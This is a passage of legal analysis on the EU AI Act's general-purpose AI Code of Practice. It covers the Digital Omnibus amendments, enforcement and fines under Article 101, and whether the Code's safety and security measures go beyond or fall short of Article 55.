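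The Member States lost influence. Their representatives on the Board used to share responsibility for the adequacy assessment and now give an opinion on it. They also lost the committee vote, although only the Commission could have called for one. Companies that have not signed the Code are somewhat better protected, because the Commission can no longer give it general validity and perhaps make it compulsory for them. The Commission keeps its fallback power under Article 56(9).

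Recital 41 explains the deletion. It states that the Commission should adopt harmonised conditions by implementing act only where strictly necessary, and that codes do not need such an act because they have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. It adds that providers "should be able to rely" on codes assessed as adequate under Article 56(6). This is the clearest official statement of what the Code does, and it supports the position the Commission took in its guidelines a year earlier.

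The recital cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2) as the basis for relying on codes, but the legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2) instead of Article 54(2), which concerns the representatives that non-European providers must appoint in the Union. Osborne Clarke's text follows the recital literally and attaches its explanatory note to Article 54(2).

They also left Article 55(2) unchanged, so its third sentence still refers to an "approved" code, although the Act no longer has a procedure for approving a code under Article 56. If the word kept its old technical meaning, no signatory could satisfy the condition, and all of them would have to show alternative means of compliance. Recital 41 supports the sensible reading, that "approved" means "assessed as adequate". Replacing that one word in the article would have removed the doubt. Some official guidance is also out of date. *Secondary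 Legislation / Implementing Acts*, on a Portuguese government website, still lists approving a code and giving it general validity among the Commission's optional powers.

The Omnibus has no transitional rule for the assessments of August 2025. They presumably remain valid, since recital 41 refers to codes assessed as adequate without distinguishing between the old and new procedures. A substantially revised Code would probably need a new assessment, which the Commission would make alone after consulting the Board.

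### Supervision and fines since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them in the first year. According to the European Commission, enforcement begins on 2 August 2026 for new models and on 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. The 2026 date applies to the models that the leading companies released that year.

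The Commission can now request documents, evaluate a model itself, ask a provider to take measures, and impose fines. Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with turnover of EUR 10 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 300 million.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers, including on-site inspections and daily penalty payments, but only over the AI systems under its exclusive supervision. For a breach of Article 55, the Commission still has to use the powers over models it already had.

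Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine. The Commission must show that the provider infringed the Act, for instance by failing to provide the adequate security required by point (d) of Article 55(1). A broken security commitment would be useful evidence of that, but the provider could answer that it had protected the model adequately in another way. By contrast, if a provider offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding by decision under Article 93(3).

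Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments in codes of practice into account when it sets a fine, but does not require it to lower the fine because of them. The Commission's guidelines treat these commitments as a possible mitigating factor. That makes sense for a signatory that kept its commitments and still fell short of the Act, but a company that signed the Code and then ignored it would have little claim to a lower fine.

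For most signatories, the more useful benefit is lighter supervision. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes the Commission's promise of a "reduced administrative burden" and reports that signatories would also have more legal certainty. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. These statements describe how the Commission intends to use its discretion and, unlike a presumption of conformity, do not limit what it may find.

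Twenty-six companies signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so the Commission expects it to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. xAI is in the same position as any other signatory on Article 55, and therefore on technical mitigations.

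The Act does not clearly provide for a choice like xAI's. Article 56(7) allows providers whose models pose no systemic risk to limit themselves to the part of a code that covers Article 53, which is the reverse of what xAI did. The Commission accepted the signature anyway, and nobody has an obvious interest in challenging it.

The AI Office also runs a Signatory Taskforce, where it and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code. Article 56 does not provide for this body. Its discussions may influence what the Office regards as good practice, for example on testing safeguards, but they cannot change what Article 55 requires.

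No fine under Article 101 appears to have become public by early December 2026, four months after the power to impose such fines took effect. The courts have therefore had no opportunity to decide how much weight to give adherence to the Code, or what "approved" now means.

Providers cannot currently claim a presumption of conformity with Article 55, whether or not they follow the Code, because there is no harmonised standard for that article and the Commission does not appear to have requested one. In April 2025, an article on Verfassungsblog described the discussions on standards for general-purpose models as early and mostly informal. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request new standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk AI systems (see the amended Article 40 in the Future of Life Institute's text). Providers will probably rely on the Code, or on their own alternative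 means, for several more years.

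## Disputed requirements and the limits of Article 55

Article 55 is so short that almost any detailed mitigation measure can look like an addition to it. Martin Ebers objected to the Code's third draft on this ground in April 2025, in the Verfassungsblog article where he also predicted a presumption of conformity. Other critics complained that the same draft demanded too little.

### Ebers's argument that the draft went too far

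Ebers's argument has three premises:

1. A code of practice may only clarify duties that the Act already contains.
2. The third draft added new duties. Ebers's main example is Commitment II.11, under which providers would obtain independent outside assessments before releasing a model. The other two examples concern copyright, such as checking whether data from third parties came from web crawlers that respect websites' instructions.
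3. The Commission would have to adopt the Code by implementing act, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that such acts may not amend or supplement a law, even in its non-essential elements.

Ebers concluded that approving the draft unchanged would exceed the Commission's powers, because only the Parliament and the Council could impose the new requirements.

The constitutional part of this argument failed because it relied on a limit on implementing acts, and the Code took effect without the Commission adopting one. But Ebers could still be right that the Code misstates what the Act requires.

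One reply is that a code may do more than clarify, because under Article 56(2) codes should cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), written before the third draft appeared, argues along these lines that codes can translate legal duties into technical terms, spread good practice, and let companies commit to more than the law demands. It suggests that the Commission promise not to enforce the extra commitments, since companies would otherwise have little reason to make them.

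The Code does not separate commitments that explain the Act from commitments that go further, although that would be a workable design. All ten commitments in the Safety and Security Chapter cite Article 55(1), and the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code in its preamble as guidance on complying with Articles 53 and 55. The Code thus presents its measures as ways of meeting existing duties, and it is fair to judge them on that basis.

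Another reply is that the Code is voluntary, so a company that objects can decline to sign. This supports the Code's lawfulness, but Ebers had anticipated the argument and expected the Code to shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the Act even for companies that chose other means of compliance. The Commission later suggested a gap analysis to non-signatories, which supports that prediction.

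Meta also complained of overreach when it refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures going far beyond the scope of the Act. He did not identify those measures in the statement, so his claim cannot be checked against the Act's text. xAI was more specific, complaining of overreach in the copyright provisions, not the chapter it signed.

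### What survives of the argument

Ebers also claimed that the Court of Justice would recognise the Code as "part of EU law", as it has recognised harmonised standards. If so, the Code would have to satisfy the rule of law in both its content and the way it was made. Ebers based this claim partly on a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not create, and partly on the Code's practical influence, which plenty of non-binding guidance also has. The claim is therefore weak, though no court has ruled on it.

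The complaint about the loose drafting procedure is more convincing. But Ebers exaggerated in writing that the process had no input from the Parliament and no oversight from Member States. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs met representatives of both, though those meetings gave neither a vote.

The adequacy assessment of August 2025 also does not settle whether the Code exceeds the Act's requirements, because a code that covered every duty in Articles 53 and 55 and added others could still pass. The question would most likely reach a court if the Commission fined a provider for omitting something that the Code requires and the Act arguably does not. The Commission would then have to show that Article 55 itself imposes the duty.

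### Why the text changed

The changes between drafts are limited evidence of what the Act allows, because the chairs' reasons are only partly public. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains many of its changes from the second draft, including three made for reasons other than a limit in Article 55. The chairs made the security commitment less prescriptive at stakeholders' request. They dropped fixed six-monthly re-evaluations to avoid unnecessary work, and they dropped monitoring of retired models because it seemed hard to carry out.

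The chairs published no comparable explanation for the final text. Their July 2025 statement, on the Future of Life Institute's page, mentions "challenging legal constraints" without naming any, and their confidentiality declarations run until 10 July 2030. Legal considerations clearly played some part. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists legal advice from the AI Office as part of the process, and *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* reports that the chairs delayed the third draft partly to make it legally robust. But a softer final text could equally reflect cost, lobbying or a change of mind.

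Of the disputed requirements, whistleblower protection comes closest to having a documented legal reason for its change. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report risks. In the final text, non-retaliation is only one of several examples of a healthy risk culture. In their statement, the chairs describe a legal gap in whistleblower protection that remains despite the Act, but they do not say that this gap caused the change.

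The table compares the wording of four disputed requirements.

| Requirement | *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* | Final text by Samwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Independent external checks | Commitment II.11: external "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before release | Appendix 3.5: external "model evaluations"; Appendix 4.5: external security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate" |
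| Not releasing, or withdrawing, a model | Measure II.5.2: "appropriate steps" to make the risk acceptable, with withholding or withdrawal among the options | Measure 4.2: signatories "will only proceed" if the risk is acceptable, and will withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall "as necessary" |
| Mitigation before release | Measure II.2.2: assessment and any necessary mitigation at milestones fixed before training | Measure 1.2: continuous mitigation, with "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points and a full assessment at least before release |
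| Security level | Commitment II.7: "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | Measure 6.1: a Security Goal that the signatory defines, covering certain attackers as a minimum |

### Independent external checks

The law firm Slaughter and May reported that technology industry bodies found the external risk assessments in the Code's third draft "burdensome". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, welcomed changes that made these assessments harder to avoid.

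The final text narrows the role of outside evaluators from assessing risk to testing the model, and moves the requirement from its own commitment to an appendix. The requirement is still substantial, because a signatory can skip outside testing only if the model is about as safe as one that has already qualified as safe, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluators. A signatory that finds none must count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

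The best support in the Act for external testing is recital 114, which mentions "internal or independent external testing" where appropriate. Article 55(1)(a) also requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art, which could come to include external testing if the leading companies all use it.

But the recital is also the best evidence for the objection, because the word "or" makes external testing an alternative to internal testing. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the legislators provided for outside scrutiny but did not tell providers to arrange it themselves. Ebers is right that the Act contains no general duty to hire outside evaluators, and the Commission would struggle to fine a provider merely for relying on a capable internal team.

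The security reviews in Appendix 4.5 are easier to defend. Point (d) requires adequate protection, and a company without enough security expertise can hardly tell whether its protection is adequate unless someone else checks.

### Not releasing or withdrawing a model

The legal basis evidently did not soften every requirement, since the final text is stricter than the third draft on unacceptable risk. The third draft required a provider facing such a risk to take appropriate steps, for example by withholding the model. Under Measure 4.2 of the final text, the provider may not proceed until the risk is acceptable.

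Other parts of the same process became less strict. Under the third draft, a provider had to designate at least one tier of each main risk as unacceptable, particularly without mitigations. The final text requires only a tier that the model has not reached. The chairs also dropped a duty to consider further mitigation when the risk was already acceptable.

Article 55(1)(b) supports Measure 4.2 because it covers risks that stem from placing a model on the market. If no safeguard is good enough, the only way to mitigate such a risk is to keep the model off the market.

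The objection is that the Act leaves the decision to restrict, withdraw or recall a model to the Commission, which can request these measures under Article 93. Article 20 directly requires providers of high-risk AI systems to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. The legislators included no such duty for models, which suggests that they left it out deliberately.

This objection is serious but not decisive. Article 93 does not suggest that a provider may keep offering a dangerous model until the Commission intervenes. Also, under Measure 4.2, the invented signatory Larkfield decides whether its model L5 meets its own criteria, while Article 93 lets the Commission reject Larkfield's answer. Measure 4.2 is therefore a reasonable reading of "mitigate" where it restricts a model's release, but it is harder to justify where it also stops a company from developing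 a model.

### Development and internal use

The third draft devoted a commitment to assessing and mitigating risks across the lifecycle, including during development. A provider might have set a milestone at every two- to fourfold increase in effective training compute, a measure that also reflects better algorithms. At each milestone, it would have considered whether the model could reach a new risk tier before the next milestone. If so, it would have needed adequate mitigations in place first.

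The provider would also have sent the AI Office an assessment of the particular model within four weeks of notifying the Office that the model met, or would meet, the systemic-risk condition. The assessment would have covered planned mitigations and risks during development, for example if AI was making the company's researchers five times as productive.

The final text no longer includes this early assessment of a particular model, although the AI Office still receives the company's general safety framework before release. Providers had complained about paperwork, and the chairs wrote in the third draft that they expected to streamline these assessments further. This suggests that they removed this one to reduce paperwork, though the reason is only partly documented. The Ada Lovelace Institute had welcomed the draft's "mechanism for pre-deployment information sharing", which was probably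 this assessment.

The final text still covers internal use. The glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, Measure 4.2 applies to that use, and the model report must describe how the signatory uses the model to develop or oversee other models.

The word "development" in Article 55(1)(b) is the best support for the disputed requirements. Recital 114 also refers to the entire lifecycle, which, under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, starts with the main pre-training run.

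However, under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

The provisions are easiest to reconcile for models that a company later releases. Such a company has to deal with risks that arose during development, such as a hidden flaw from tampered training data, and can hardly do so if it only starts looking for them on release day. The legal basis is much weaker for a model that never reaches the market. Suppose Larkfield trains a more powerful model, L6, and only ever uses it to write training software for the next one. By signing the Code, Larkfield has promised not to use L6 if the risk is unacceptable, but if it broke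 that promise, the Commission might be unable to enforce Article 55. Larkfield could rely less on recital 97 if L6 also helped to run a service for customers.

### A fixed security level

The final text no longer requires RAND's SL3, but it keeps most of what that level meant. Every Security Goal must cover the outside attacker described in the Code's glossary. That description matches, almost word for word, RAND's description of the attackers SL3 should withstand, but gives the budget in euros instead of dollars.

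The chairs dropped the reference to a higher RAND level, SL4, for providers that foresee attacks by stronger adversaries such as states. Signatories must now include any "other expected threat actors" in their goal, which leaves more to their judgment. The final text also focuses on the model's parameters, but the third draft explicitly covered "associated assets" such as training code and algorithmic insights.

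In other respects, the final text is more demanding. The third draft gave encryption, access controls and background checks only as examples of how to reach SL3, whereas Appendix 4 of the final text makes them defaults that a signatory must follow or match. The chairs had moved away from prescribing particular measures in the third draft, so this was a partial return to their earlier approach.

Point (d) gives good legal support for a minimum level of protection, because whether protection is "adequate" has to be judged against some attacker. The best objection is that adequacy depends on the circumstances under recital 115, so a single level might be excessive for some models. The final text largely addresses this by phasing in measures and by adding an exemption, absent from the third draft, for models weaker than an openly available one.

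Article 55 therefore probably allowed a fixed minimum. The drafters could even have kept the wider protection for associated assets, since recital 115 lists algorithms and data sets among the things to secure.

### The complaint that the Code asks too little

The Ada Lovelace Institute described the safeguards in the third draft as "considerably diluted" from the first and objected that the chairs had narrowed the range of risks. It also thought the draft relied largely on what companies were already doing or had promised. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in three of the working groups but not Working Group 3, warned that the draft was moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

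In March 2025, several Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act similarly complained to the Commission that the draft Code made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy largely voluntary. They argued that this narrowed a law the legislators had already agreed.

The legal case for this criticism is strong. The definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights, recital 110 mentions discrimination and threats to democratic values, and Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and does not rank them. Yet the third draft of the Code required providers to address a short list of risks in every case, while they had to address other risks only if these were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Earlier drafts had treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk in its own right.

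The draft's best defence is that Article 3(65) itself requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A recruitment tool built on a much weaker model can discriminate too, so discrimination will often fail that test. This justifies examining such risks case by case, but not assuming that they are rarely systemic. A frontier model might, for example, make it possible to monitor and profile an entire population in a way that weaker models could not.

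The final text (Samwald et al.) partly addresses the critics' objections. It requires every signatory to compile a list of possible risks across five areas, including fundamental rights and society as a whole, and to draw on examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy, non-consensual intimate images and concentration of power. Harmful manipulation, which signatories must always address, also covers some threats to democracy.

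But the signatory still decides which of the other risks are systemic, and so which of them it has to mitigate. If Larkfield concludes that L5's discriminatory tendencies are not a systemic risk, Commitment 5 requires no safeguards against them. The Act would have allowed the drafters to require more, at least for rights risks that grow with a model's capabilities.

Unlike Ebers's objection, this one falls within the adequacy assessment, because a code that leaves out part of a duty does not cover that duty. The Commission found the Code adequate anyway. That finding cannot narrow Article 55, so a provider must still mitigate a systemic risk to fundamental rights even if it followed the Code's process and missed the risk. The preamble to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* similarly stated that gaps in the Code do not absolve providers of their responsibility. The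 final chapter omits this statement, but providers remain responsible under the Act.
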